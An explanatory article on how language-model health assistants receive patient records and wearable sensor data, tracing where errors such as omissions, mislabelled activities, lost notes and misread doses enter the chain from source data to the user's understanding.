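# Health assistants that read patient records: how language models are given personal health data, and how often their answers are wrong

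## What is a record-grounded health assistant?

A record-grounded health assistant is a language model that answers health questions using one person's data, which software gives it when a question is asked. The data may be test results, diagnoses, prescriptions and doctors' notes from a hospital's files, or the steps, sleep and heart rate that a watch or phone logs. Some of these assistants are for the public, and others help doctors and nurses find something in a patient's chart without reading all of it.

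Suppose a woman gets a blood test back and types, "Is my new kidney result worse?" A model that has only this question can explain that laboratories usually report kidney function as eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter the blood, and that a lower number is generally worse. It can also ask her for the number. But it can't tell her whether her result is worse, because it has neither the new result nor an earlier one to compare it with.

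Suppose the model also receives her record, which contains eGFR results of 58 from last week, 74 from March and 76 from the year before, and a medication list that includes ibuprofen. It can now answer that her eGFR has dropped 16 points since March, that ibuprofen can reduce kidney function, and that she should ask her doctor about repeating the test soon, since one low reading may be temporary. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) lists comparing a new result with earlier ones first among the uses of the company's assistant for the public.

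### From the record to the prompt

A language model is a program that has learned the patterns of language, and a good deal of medical knowledge, from a very large amount of text. It writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A short common word is usually one token, while a drug name may take several.

The model gets the woman's kidney results only through the prompt, which is all the text it receives before it answers. Here the prompt contains her question, the data from her record and a system prompt, in which the developer tells the model how to behave. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), which tests assistants for doctors, reproduces several system prompts. One tells the model to act as a clinical assistant that combines a value from the patient's record with clinical knowledge, and to begin its answer with a sentence giving that value, its units and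 whether it is normal.

The medical data usually come from an electronic health record, which holds the notes, test results, diagnoses and prescriptions that a health provider stores about a patient. These records can be very long. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 68 Stanford patients with long histories. The median patient had 400 notes, and one had 9,319. Records like these often exceed even the largest context window, which is the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once.

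Some of the record therefore has to be left out. Many hospital systems fill the window with the most recent notes and drop the rest. The alternative is retrieval, which selects the parts of a large record that seem relevant to the question and puts only those in the prompt. Retrieval software may look for passages that share words with the question or are close to it in meaning, or it may let the model run one search after another until it has enough. Scout, which clinicians at Duke University's hospitals use to ask questions about a patient's chart, lets the model search repeatedly. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* that Scout uses a median of 390,000 tokens per task for ordinary users and 630,000 for the heaviest fifth of users.

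A hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact although neither the supplied data nor medical knowledge supports it. For example, the model might report an eGFR of 81 from 2023 when the woman had no test that year. An omission is a relevant fact that is in the record but missing from the answer, such as a reading of 63 in July, which would show that her decline began months ago.

Researchers weigh fabrications and omissions differently. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* uses an automatic answer-checker that is prompted to look for values that appear nowhere in the patient's data, but also to be lenient, since "minor omissions are acceptable". Cahoon and colleagues argue that omissions may be more dangerous than hallucinations, because an answer can look plausible and accurate while leaving out something critical, and only a careful chart review would reveal the gap. This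 seems right for long records, because a clinician with time to reread the chart would have had less reason to ask the assistant. Cahoon and colleagues measure omission by fact recall, the share of reference facts that an answer contains, and pair it with fact precision, the share of the answer's facts that are in the reference.

### The patient's data and the medical literature

Grounding an answer means tying it to a source that someone can check, and the kidney question needs two different sources. Someone could check in the woman's record that her eGFR fell from 74 to 58, but would need the drug's label or published research to check that ibuprofen can reduce kidney function. Without her record, a model couldn't tell her whether her eGFR had dropped, even if it had every paper on kidney disease.

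OpenAI offers the two kinds of grounding as separate plugins for ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for hospitals and other health organisations. One plugin, Healthcare Public Data, searches official public sources and, according to OpenAI's help pages, does not access patient charts. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) lists nine public sources. They include PubMed, an index of biomedical papers; DailyMed, which holds US drug labels; and CMS Coverage, which holds Medicare's rules on what it pays for. The other plugin connects to a hospital's installation of Epic, a widely used brand of record software, and brings in the patient's chart.

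A hospital that switches on both plugins has an assistant with both kinds of grounding, and many systems combine them in some form. MedEduChat, a tool reviewed in *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026), uses a prostate cancer patient's diagnosis, treatment history and notes from the hospital's systems to write lay explanations that follow the concepts of a national cancer guideline. Fifteen patients and three clinicians tried it. The patients' scores for confidence about their health rose by about four points, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the explanations were right. Both kinds of grounding had difficulties, as some records were incomplete and some patients asked about things beyond the tool's educational purpose.

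Scout stays much closer to the chart. Every claim has a citation that opens the source note or data point, and Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment. This limits what can go wrong, since a clinician can settle most disputes about an answer by clicking the citation. Within these limits, Scout could report to the woman's doctor that her eGFR had fallen, but the doctor would decide what to do about it.

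An assistant can ground its answers well in patient charts but poorly in public sources, or the reverse, so it makes sense to test the two separately. OpenAI did, but it measured safety for charts and accuracy for public sources. Physicians gave 4,363 ratings to answers from connected charts, across 27 clinical uses, and judged 99.1% of the responses safe. For answers from public sources, ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians rated accuracy as "good" or better in 93.2% of answers from CMS Coverage and 98.6% from DailyMed. The safety and accuracy figures aren't comparable, because a rater could reasonably call an answer safe even though it left out a test result that the doctor would have wanted.

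### Assistants for the public and tools for clinicians

The main example available to the public is Health in ChatGPT, which lets users connect Apple Health and records from US hospital systems. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced it in January for a small group of early users, gave "How's my cholesterol trending?" as a sample question, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In July, OpenAI began rolling it out to adults across the United States.

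By then, according to OpenAI, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health questions, up from the 230 million it had reported in January. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults that June, found that 34% used chatbots for at least one health reason and 20% used them to help understand lab results. These figures cover all kinds of health questions, including those from people who have not connected any records.

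Chart-question tools for clinicians have fewer users, but each person uses them more. Stanford's hospital system launched one, ChatEHR, in the summer of 2025. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes it as a chat window inside the record software, where staff can narrow the dates and types of data before asking a question. Stanford University (2025) gives simple sample questions: whether the patient has any allergies, what the latest cholesterol test showed, and whether the patient has had a colonoscopy and if it was normal. At Duke, 2,635 people gave Scout 80,465 tasks in eleven months. Yeh and colleagues classed 40% of those tasks as requests to summarise or synthesise information, and 16% as requests to retrieve it.

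Clinicians and patients also use these assistants under different conditions. Duke required clinicians to finish a short course, averaging about eleven minutes, before they could use the hospital-wide version of Scout. The Epic plugin for ChatGPT can read a chart but cannot change it or place orders, and OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* leaves clinicians responsible for reviewing the underlying record. OpenAI also tells members of the public to verify important information and to discuss medical decisions with a professional, but patients have far fewer means of verifying it than clinicians do.

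Which of an assistant's mistakes go unnoticed depends a good deal on who reads the answer. The woman with the kidney result has one advantage over her doctor, because she knows whether she still takes ibuprofen and her doctor may not. But her doctor would see at once if the assistant had concluded too much from a single test result.

### The error chain

A wrong answer to the kidney question can start in any of five places, which together make up the error chain: the source data, the selection, the reading, the medical inference and the user's understanding. A mistake in one tends to affect the later ones, because they depend on the earlier results.

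*Source data.* Suppose the woman stopped taking ibuprofen in the spring, but nobody removed it from her medication list. The assistant then wrongly identifies ibuprofen as the cause, and nobody looks for the real one. The answer matches the record, so the error is not a hallucination, and checking the answer against the record would not catch it. OpenAI warns users of Health in ChatGPT that a medication may stay listed after they stop taking it, and lets them remove such entries once they have connected their records.

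*Selection.* Suppose instead that an emergency-room note from the week of the blood test describes two days of vomiting, but the software leaves it out of the prompt. Dehydration can temporarily lower eGFR, so that note may matter more than anything else in the file. Cahoon and colleagues found a real case like this. They asked GPT-5.4 about the plan doctors made when a patient first developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and the model could not identify the note because it was outside the context window.

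In Scout, searching a patient's entire history cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for searching 30 days. Between May and July 2026, Duke gradually replaced the all-time option with a two-year window. A search limited to that window finds an older fact only if somebody has repeated it in a newer note. In testing that May, Duke's developers also found a rarer fault. A retrieval component could fail partway through a task and leave Scout without supporting evidence when it wrote the final answer. The developers moved the check for evidence to just before the answer.

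In a *reading* error, the right text is in the prompt but the model misinterprets it. Clinicians often copy old findings into new notes, so March's result of 74 may reappear in a note from last week. A model that mistakes the note's date for the test's date will tell the woman that nothing has changed. When Cahoon and colleagues asked about one patient's most recent urinary tract infection, a model that was given the recent notes merged separate hospital admissions, missed the laboratory report and left out the bacterium responsible.

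Doses caused a similar problem in April 2026, when clinicians evaluating a discharge-summary task in Scout found that the model occasionally misread dose descriptions in running text and then added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and according to Yeh and colleagues, only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. The team caught it before any affected text entered a patient's chart.

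A selection error and a reading error can look the same because either can leave a fact out of the answer. A developer can tell them apart by checking the logs to see whether the fact was in the prompt, but a patient generally can't.

*Medical inference.* The model may get every number and date right and still tell the woman that she has chronic kidney disease. That diagnosis requires an abnormality that lasts at least three months, and she has only one low reading, from a week ago. The model could also wrongly assure her that a 16-point drop needs no follow-up.

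*The user's understanding.* Finally, even if all of this goes well, the user may misunderstand the answer. Suppose the assistant correctly advises her to stay off ibuprofen until she has repeated the test, and she buys naproxen instead, not realizing that it belongs to the same class of painkillers and can affect the kidneys in the same way. Anyone who read the conversation afterwards would find a correct answer and might not notice her mistake.

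## How do sensor readings and activity labels reach the model?

A smartwatch mostly measures light and motion. It shines light into the skin and records how much comes back, which changes slightly with every heartbeat. Its accelerometer records acceleration in three directions many times a second. Software then turns the light signal into a heart rate and the motion signal into an activity label, such as "walking", for a stretch of time. An assistant may receive the signals themselves, the heart rate and the label, or only a weekly average.

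Suppose a man goes for a ten-minute run at lunchtime, and his heart rate reaches about 150 beats a minute. In the evening he asks an assistant, "Was my heart rate normal today?" The answer depends on whether the model receives that reading and whether it also receives anything showing that he was running.

Pasting every sensor reading into the prompt is rarely practical. One heart-rate value a minute makes 1,440 values a day and 525,600 a year. Even if each value takes only two tokens, one for the number and one for the comma after it, a year of heart rate alone takes more than a million tokens. Watches also record other measurements. In *SensorLM*, Zhang, Ayush and colleagues (2025) used 26 measurements a minute, or 37,440 values a day, and estimated that one day of this data takes over 200,000 tokens. At that rate, a year would take more than 73 million.

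Developers have four main ways around this. They can paste in a small part of the data as text, compute summaries and labels beforehand, let the model write code that runs on the full data, or train an encoder, a separate neural network that converts sensor signals into a form that can be matched with language. Each has drawbacks, and a system can combine them.

### Numbers as text

Kim, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-LLM*, tested the simplest method, writing the data into the prompt as text, on twelve language models and ten tasks, such as estimating a person's stress or sleep quality. One of their example prompts lists averages over fourteen days: 812 steps, a resting heart rate of 66.54, 487 minutes of sleep and a mood of 3 out of 5. The model then has to rate how ready the person is for exercise on a scale from 0 to 10.

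A second version of the prompt replaces most of the averages with daily values. The step count is missing on some days, shown as "NaN" ("not a number"). The calories are missing on the same days, but the resting heart rate and sleep are there, so the person was probably wearing the device at least part of the time. Someone who saw only the average of 812 steps would conclude that this person had hardly walked for two weeks.

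More detail did not always improve predictions. Kim and colleagues found that daily values helped some models but not GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. On average, adding a plain definition of what the model had to predict helped most. Recognising activities from steps, calories and heart rate went badly. Without worked examples, GPT-4 named the right activity 22.6% of the time, while always choosing the most common one would have scored 14.3%. A much smaller model that Kim and colleagues trained on these tasks reached 51.0%.

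Newer models still have trouble with long series of numbers given as text. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,084 multiple-choice questions about the data of 200 real users, with up to 500 days for each. GPT-5.4 answered 51.2% correctly when it received the data as rows of text, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten options. Rearranging the text made almost no difference, and adding summary statistics raised the best score only to 51.9%. Charts gave much worse results, with accuracy dropping to 36.6% when each signal had a separate plot.

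Even these rows heavily summarised the raw data, with one value per measurement per day. The lunchtime run would appear only in the day's totals and, if the watch had recognised it as exercise, as an exercise session with a duration and an average heart rate.

### Summaries and labels

A summary is short, but a model can use it to answer only the questions its designer had in mind. Suppose the man's heart rate is 150 for the ten minutes of his run and 65 for the rest of the day. His average is 79 for that hour and under 66 for the whole day. Both figures are correct, but a model couldn't detect the run from either one. A daily maximum would include the 150 but wouldn't show that he was running.

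Activity labels are supposed to explain the sensor readings. Ferrara (2024), in *Large Language Models for Wearable Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, describes two older ways to produce them. In the first, engineers choose features of the motion signal, such as its average strength or how much it varies, and a simple classifier like a decision tree uses them to identify the activity. In the second, a neural network learns the features itself, which saves engineers work but requires many labelled examples. In both cases, faulty sensors and the wearer's movement can make the data noisy or incomplete.

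A label compresses sensor data far more than an average does, because it reduces thousands of measurements to one word. The software must also choose that word from a list. If the list contains only sitting, walking and running, an hour of cycling will get one of those three labels. Many classifiers compute a score for each possible activity, but the prompt may contain only the highest-scoring label, so the model can't distinguish a near-tie between "sitting" and "walking" from a clear case.

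A model can also be given too many summaries. A person with a watch, a sleep tracker and a mood diary may have dozens of daily measurements. In *Query-Conditioned Graph Retrieval for Contextualized LLM Reasoning in Personalized Wearable Data*, Lu, Abbasian and Rahmani (2026) argue that sending them all costs more and makes the answers worse, while sending too few limits what the model can work out. Their system stores 52 wearable measurements as a network, with stronger links between those that tend to be related. For each question, it selects the measurements mentioned and their closest neighbours in the network.

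The system weights neighbours differently depending on how the question is worded. "Do you think I am stressed?" is a yes-or-no question, so the system gives less weight to measurements that have recently been unusual. It gives them more weight for a more open question, such as "I am feeling stressed, do you have an idea why?" In comparisons with simpler methods, people and language models preferred the system's answers about 70% of the time. These comparisons didn't measure how often the system left out the measurement that mattered.

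### Code that runs on the data

With the third method, the data stay in a table outside the prompt, and the model writes a short program to get what it needs from them. Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues built an agent called PHIA that uses this method (*Transforming Wearable Data into Personal Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents*, 2024). The model writes a plan, runs Python code or a web search, reads the result, and then either repeats these steps or answers.

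In one example, a user asks PHIA how to feel more awake during the day. PHIA first searches for general advice and finds that adults need seven to nine hours of sleep. It then writes code that computes the user's average sleep, which is 446 minutes, or about 7.4 hours, and the share of nights under seven hours, which is 30%. The average is within the recommended range, so the short nights show up only because the model could calculate a second figure.

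Merrill and colleagues tested PHIA on 4,000 questions with definite answers, such as "How many times have I done yoga?", and it got 84% right. A version that had to write its code in one go, without the loop, got 74%, and one that received the data as a table in the prompt got 22%. All three used Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the differences come from the method. But that model is several generations old, and the data belonged to four synthetic users, created by a generator trained on records from 30,000 real users.

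The test by Lee and colleagues helps check both points because it used real data and newer models. Access to Python raised GPT-5.4's score from 51.2% to 71.3%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.9% on the same questions from text alone. A better model can apparently make up for not having Python, at least with daily values. *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, which describes Google's Personal Health Agent, still calls numerical reasoning over such data unreliable.

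Among PHIA's answers that used code, 19% included code that stopped with an error, half the rate of the one-step version without the loop. PHIA recovered from such errors in 11.4% of cases. Other mistakes are harder to notice, because a program that averages the wrong column or the wrong week still returns an ordinary-looking number. Expert reviewers found PHIA better than the one-step version at avoiding hallucinations, but not significantly better at choosing the right columns or dates.

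The platform in *HiMe* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) guards against invented numbers by keeping the user's data in a database and checking every number in an answer against the query that should have produced it. Nine of the twelve models in the main results never stated a number without a query behind it, but one small model did so in 47% of cases. The check is good for catching invented numbers, but it can't tell whether the query was the right one.

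When the model uses code, it also receives only the code's output, which Merrill and colleagues consider a benefit for privacy. If the man asks about his heart rate and the program computes the daily average, the model receives 66 but not the reading of 150. Mislabeled activities can also make an answer wrong. If the watch marked two of his runs as something else, a program that answers "How many times did I run this month?" by counting the rows marked "run" will miss those two, even though its arithmetic is correct.

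### An encoder for sensor signals

The fourth method uses an encoder to compress the signal into an embedding instead of writing it out as digits. An embedding is a list of numbers, and similar signals get similar embeddings. Training can then bring the embeddings of signals and sentences into the same space, so that the embedding of a morning of cycling is close to that of the words "outdoor bike".

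This takes many examples of sensor data paired with descriptions, which watches don't produce. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026), a survey, lists the shortage of such pairs as a main constraint. For SensorLM, Zhang, Ayush and colleagues used software to write the descriptions from 59.7 million hours of data from more than 103,000 people. Some descriptions give statistics, such as the day's average heart rate. Others describe the shape of the signal, such as a rise or a sudden drop, or state what the person was doing, for example that an outdoor bike ride lasted from minute 550 to minute 561.

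SensorLM is trained on two tasks. In the first, it learns to match each day of sensor data with its caption, by making their embeddings more similar to each other than to those of the other captions and days in the batch. In the second, it learns to generate the caption from the sensor data, one token at a time. To recognise an activity after training, SensorLM compares the signal's embedding with those of the candidate labels and picks the closest.

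In a test with twenty activities, SensorLM scored 0.84 on AUROC, the chance that a real example of an activity gets a higher score than an example of something else. Guessing gives 0.5, and two general language models that received the same data as text scored 0.50 and 0.51. The encoder did clearly better, but a user would find it less accurate than 0.84 suggests. When SensorLM had to name one of the twenty activities, its accuracy, averaged over the activities, was 31%.

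SensorLM's encoder learns about activities from captions that name them. When Zhang, Ayush and colleagues trained versions without those captions, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is chance level. So the encoder also needs activity labels, but during training, and any wrong labels in the training data gave it wrong examples. They also show a SensorLM caption that is only partly correct, and they state that the model is not a validated diagnostic tool.

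SensorLM matches and describes signals, but it is not an assistant. *MotionTeller* (Zhang, Pillai and colleagues, 2025) connects an encoder to an existing language model. The encoder turns a day's movement, recorded as 1,440 values, into an embedding, and a small network converts that embedding into the form the language model normally uses for words. The language model then writes a summary of the day.

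MotionTeller receives data for every minute of the man's run, but it was trained on summaries that GPT-4o wrote from only 24 hourly averages for each day. In those averages, a ten-minute run would have made an hour look only slightly more active.

An encoder also makes mistakes harder to trace, because nobody can tell by reading an embedding that it contains a heart rate of 150. When the model gets readings as text or through code, a developer can look up the number it used for a given sentence.

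### Guardian Angel, from wrist to prompt

Guardian Angel combines raw numbers with summaries and labels, and its designers have published enough detail to trace a reading from the sensor to the model. Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues designed it for low- and middle-income countries and describe it in *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026). The system consists of a screenless wristband, whose parts cost $12.72, and an assistant that users talk to on WhatsApp.

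The band records in four-second bursts. Each burst contains 664 numbers: 124 readings of infrared light, 124 of red light, 408 acceleration values across the three directions, four temperatures from the wrist and four from the surrounding air. Four seconds is a short time to measure a pulse. At 75 beats a minute, the heart beats five times in a burst, so a method that only counts beats will be off by 15 beats a minute if it misses one.

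An app on the user's phone filters the signals. For the light readings, it keeps frequencies between 0.5 and 2.5 cycles a second, which correspond to heart rates of 30 to 150 beats a minute. The man's heart rate during his run is right at the upper limit, so if he sprinted, the filter would start to weaken the signal the system uses. The app sends its data to a server every four minutes, or immediately if it flags something unusual.

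The server sends the numbers to GPT-4o-mini as text. Ahsan and colleagues prompt the model to give the heart rate and blood oxygen "values you think it represents", an activity label, a sentence about what the user might be doing, and the temperatures. They also instruct it to return "N/A" if the data are invalid. They set the model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is, to a rather high 1.3, so the same burst could produce somewhat different heart rates on different runs.

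The reply has a fixed format, with a field for each value. For a burst during the run, it might contain a heart rate of 150, a blood oxygen of 97%, the activity "running" and a skin temperature. The format has no field for how clean the signal was or how uncertain the estimate is, so good and poor readings look the same from this point on.

The system then combines these values with the user's earlier trends, personal details and alert thresholds, writes a short health summary, and marks it as urgent or not urgent. Urgent messages get an extra quality check before the user receives them, and the system stores the event in its long-term memory.

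When the man sends his question, the system assembles a new prompt for the model that will answer. It contains:

- his recent heart rate, blood oxygen and other readings, with the times
- his profile, including age, body mass index and medical background
- past events that the system marked as urgent
- the latest part of the conversation
- instructions for the task and for the format of the answer

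The system can also add passages from medical literature. A router chooses the model, from GPT-4o-mini for a simple request up to the more expensive o1 for one that seems risky. None of these models needs the original 664 numbers. If the first step got the heart rate or the activity wrong, even the best model starts with that error.

### A value for every burst

Ahsan and colleagues tested the first step on 1,003 traces from a public dataset of 22 healthy people, which includes reference values for heart rate and blood oxygen. They compared GPT-4o-mini with two conventional tools, a widely used open-source program for heart rate and blood oxygen and a small neural network for activities.

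| | Conventional | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average heart-rate error (beats a minute) | 22.49 | 11.96 |
| Average blood-oxygen error (percentage points) | 2.30 | 1.39 |
| Segments with a heart-rate and blood-oxygen value | 70.29% | 100% |
| Correct activity label | 32.80% | 38.48% |

The heart-rate result is better than I would have guessed for a model that was never designed to read light signals. If anything, the comparison put GPT-4o-mini at a disadvantage.

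The model's error covers all 1,003 traces, while the conventional program's error excludes those for which it gave no value. But the conventional program was a poor baseline, since its average error was above 22 beats a minute even on the segments it accepted. The blood-oxygen result is weak evidence that the model read the signal, because healthy people are nearly always between 95% and 100%, and answering 97% every time would rarely miss by more than three points.

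More than six in ten of the activity labels were wrong. The options were sitting, walking and running, so guessing would get about a third right. The conventional network did no better than that, and GPT-4o-mini did about five percentage points better.

Ahsan and colleagues make a reasonable case for always giving a value. Cheap sensors produce noisy data, and conventional software discards the noisy segments, leaving gaps that may confuse users and reduce their trust in the device. A language model can use the motion data to interpret a disturbed light signal and offer a plausible estimate. They distinguish this coverage from accuracy, and say that the values are not clinical-grade and are meant to make users aware of trends. In a trial with 20 university students, who each took part for 96 hours, self-rated mindfulness of heart rate rose from 2.15 to 3.85 on a five-point scale.

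A blank result from conventional software is also informative, because it shows that the signal was too poor to use. GPT-4o-mini was also allowed to return "N/A", yet it gave a number for all 1,003 traces, including the roughly 300 that the conventional program had left blank. The published error is an average over all the traces, so it doesn't show how far off the model was on those 300, which is needed to judge whether the extra coverage is worth having.

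The errors may not cancel out in a trend, either. Movement disturbs the light signal, so bad readings tend to cluster during exercise, and a month of them could give a consistently wrong picture of how the heart responds to it. Users may also believe the numbers. One student in the trial described being shocked when the sensors showed a high heart rate, and said, "My judgment is quite wrong". The trial did not compare the band's readings with a reference device, so we can't tell whether the student or the band was wrong. A simple compromise would be to keep the estimate and send it with the result of the quality check.

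### "Sitting" at 150 beats a minute

The heart rate for the lunchtime run could also be correct but wrongly labeled "sitting". A heart rate of 150 is ordinary during a run but much too fast for someone sitting quietly. A sensible assistant would ask about chest pain, dizziness and shortness of breath, and might tell the man to seek care promptly. The model's medical reasoning would be sound, and its answer would match the data in the prompt.

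In a system like Guardian Angel, the mistake could affect later conversations. The summary step may mark the reading as urgent. Unless the quality check compares the label with the motion data, the system stores the event in long-term memory as a racing heart at rest. When the man asks a week later whether he can drink more coffee, the prompt includes that alert but no record of a run. Ahsan and colleagues don't report such a case, but each step follows from the design they describe.

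The label can also distort summaries and the results of code. If a program estimates his resting heart rate by averaging the readings marked "sitting", and ten are 65 and one is 150, the result is almost 73. He would seem to have become less fit because the average included a reading from exercise.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the man is sitting at his desk with a heart rate of 150 and the label is "running", the assistant will probably tell him that all is well instead of alerting him, and he'd have little reason to look into his high heart rate.

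Sending the motion data along with the label may not be enough for the model to detect a conflict between them. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) gave four language models motion data that indicated one activity and a user statement that named another, such as "I'm sitting at my desk working" when the sensors indicated walking. The models followed the statement in 88.8% to 100% of the activity cases, and the largest did no better than the smallest. A correction inside the models raised their accuracy from almost zero to between 21.9% and 27.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers.

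These were fairly small models, and the conflicting words came from a user instead of from labelling software, so the result may not fully apply to larger models or software-generated labels. The problem was less severe when the sensor evidence was closer to ordinary language, which suggests a simple precaution of sending a second, readable fact with each label. The contradiction is easier to spot in "Sitting, 1,600 steps in ten minutes" than in "Sitting" followed by 408 acceleration values.

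The man could also correct the mistake by telling the assistant that he was out running. The model's tendency to accept his word over the data would then help him, as long as the answer mentioned the label so that he could notice it.

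## How do medical records reach the model?

A patient's medical records are usually spread across several places, because each hospital, clinic and laboratory keeps its own file. Before a model can use these files, the patient has to agree to share them, the providers have to send them in a format other software can read, and the assistant has to select the small part that will go into the prompt.

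Suppose a man asks a health assistant, "Can I take ibuprofen for my back pain?" In March 2019, a kidney specialist wrote in the man's notes, "CKD stage 3. Avoid NSAIDs." CKD is chronic kidney disease, and NSAIDs are the class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. Nobody added the diagnosis to his list of conditions or wrote about it again. The answer depends on that one line, and the assistant could lose it at almost every step between his records and the model.

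### From the hospital to the app

US law gives patients a right to their medical records. *LLMonFHIR* (Schmiedmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2025) traces this right to the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and a later federal rule that requires providers to let patients get their records through apps. In 2022, 69% of non-federal general hospitals reported doing so.

To connect a hospital to Health in ChatGPT, a user searches for it in the app, signs in with their account at that hospital and consents to share their data. With connections of this kind, the hospital's system then usually issues an access token, a digital key that lets the app fetch one patient's data for a limited time. On its help page *Health in ChatGPT*, OpenAI tells users to reconnect if their access has expired. In January, OpenAI said it connects to US providers through b.well, which runs a network of health-data connections.

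The data travel in a standard called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). FHIR divides a record into resources, which are small documents of fixed types. A Condition is a diagnosis, an Observation is a measurement, a MedicationRequest is a prescription and an Encounter is a visit. A shortened Observation looks like this:

```
{"resourceType": "Observation",
 "status": "final",
 "code": {"text": "eGFR"},
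 "subject": {"reference": "Patient/123"},
 "effectiveDateTime": "2026-11-27",
 "valueQuantity": {"value": 58, "unit": "mL/min/1.73 m2"}}
```

The "subject" line links to another resource, the patient. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (Knorr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a record as a network of such links. To find out whether a patient's kidney values got worse after a new prescription, software has to connect the prescription and the lab results through the patient and visit that both refer to.

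Doctors' notes usually come as attachments to another type of resource. The specialist's line therefore arrives as a few words inside a document, while a diagnosis on the man's list of conditions would be a Condition resource with its own code and date.

FHIR standardises the types of resource and how systems exchange them, but hospitals can still add fields, leave optional ones empty and use different codes for the same thing. According to Knorr and colleagues, two sites may even store the same clinical fact in different types of resource.

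The first sync takes a few minutes, or longer for a large history. OpenAI then stores the data with additional encryption. If the man disconnects the hospital, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT has already written about it stays until he deletes the conversation it appears in.

### When ChatGPT may look at the record

The January 2026 version kept health data in a separate space inside ChatGPT, with its own chats, files and memories. Information could flow into this space from a user's other chats but not back out. If a user asked a health question outside the space, ChatGPT suggested moving there.

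OpenAI found that more than 70% of testers' health-related conversations took place outside the health space, often because a question came up while they were doing something else, such as planning meals. After the July redesign, users could let ChatGPT draw on their connected data in any conversation. The Health tab remained for managing accounts and browsing records.

This matters for the ibuprofen question because many people would ask it in an ordinary chat. Ordinary chats had no access to the record under the January design. They can have access under the July design, but ChatGPT uses the data only "when relevant", so it first has to identify a general-sounding question about a painkiller as one that depends on the person's history. Users can add "@Health" to a message to make ChatGPT more likely to use the data.

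The user's permission settings also affect whether ChatGPT asks before it uses connected records. In July, it asked by default, and the user could allow this use once or always. In September, according to an early-November version of OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, new connections began to follow the user's general plugin setting, which is "Allow low-risk actions" by default. The stricter options are "Always ask" and "Allow read actions". Because the default is looser than "Allow read actions", it presumably lets ChatGPT read the record without asking each time.

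Under its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on November 19, OpenAI does not train its foundation models on synced records. But depending on the user's settings, it may use conversations that refer to those records, and content derived from them, to improve its models. In July, OpenAI had ruled out that use regardless of settings. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, reports that the relevant setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal accounts.

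After connecting a source, users review their conditions, medications and family history. They can confirm an entry, mark it as no longer current or add one that is missing. This review should catch a stopped drug that is still listed, and OpenAI also advises checking important details against the original source. Users can also make changes in conversation, for instance by writing that they no longer take a drug, and ChatGPT confirms when it has saved the update.

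These changes affect only the user's ChatGPT profile, not the hospital's own list. The man with the sore back could add his kidney disease during the review, but only if he knows about it. A patient who last heard about it from a specialist seven years ago may have forgotten it or never understood how serious it was.

### Choosing the notes

If the man doesn't add the diagnosis, the assistant has to find it in the notes. OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page how ChatGPT selects information from a synced record, but researchers have described the main methods in enough detail to try them on his question.

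Suppose his record contains 600 notes from the past twelve years, averaging 800 tokens each, for a total of 480,000 tokens. Some of the newer notes are about his back, and a few of those record that ibuprofen helped.

The software fills the window with the newest notes by adding them one by one, starting with the latest, and stopping before the total passes the limit. In one version of their test, Cahoon and colleagues set the limit at 180,000 tokens, which for this man is 225 notes, or four and a half years. The model never receives the kidney note, which is about 300,000 tokens back, but it does receive the notes in which ibuprofen helped, so it may well tell him that he has tolerated the drug before.

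A context window of 500,000 tokens would hold the whole record, but language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a very long input. Cahoon and colleagues describe a patient with a cough and breathlessness whose 2019 lung test had shown severe obstruction. Claude Opus 4.7 missed the test when it received the recent notes, even though they included it, but found it when a search had first picked out the relevant documents.

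#### Ranking by keywords

The usual formula for ranking notes by the words they share with the question is BM25, which gives each note the score

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t} \ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k+1)}{f_t+k\,(1-b+b\,L/A)}$$

The sum runs over the words *t* in the question. *N* is the number of notes, and *n* is the number that contain *t*. *f* is how often *t* appears in the note being scored, *L* is that note's length, and *A* is the average note length. The developer chooses *k* and *b*, often 1.2 and 0.75. The first factor gives rare words more weight. The second raises the score when a word is repeated, but by less each time, and keeps long notes from scoring higher just because they contain more words.

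Software usually drops very common words, which leaves "ibuprofen", "back" and "pain". If 12 of the 600 notes contain "ibuprofen", 150 contain "back" and 240 contain "pain", the words' weights are 3.87, 1.38 and 0.92. In a note of average length that contains each word once, the second factor is 1, so the note scores 6.17.

The kidney note contains none of the three words, so it scores 0, the same as a note about an eye test. If only three notes contain "NSAIDs", a search for that word would have given the kidney note a score of about 5.1 and put it near the top. But the man didn't use that word, and most patients wouldn't.

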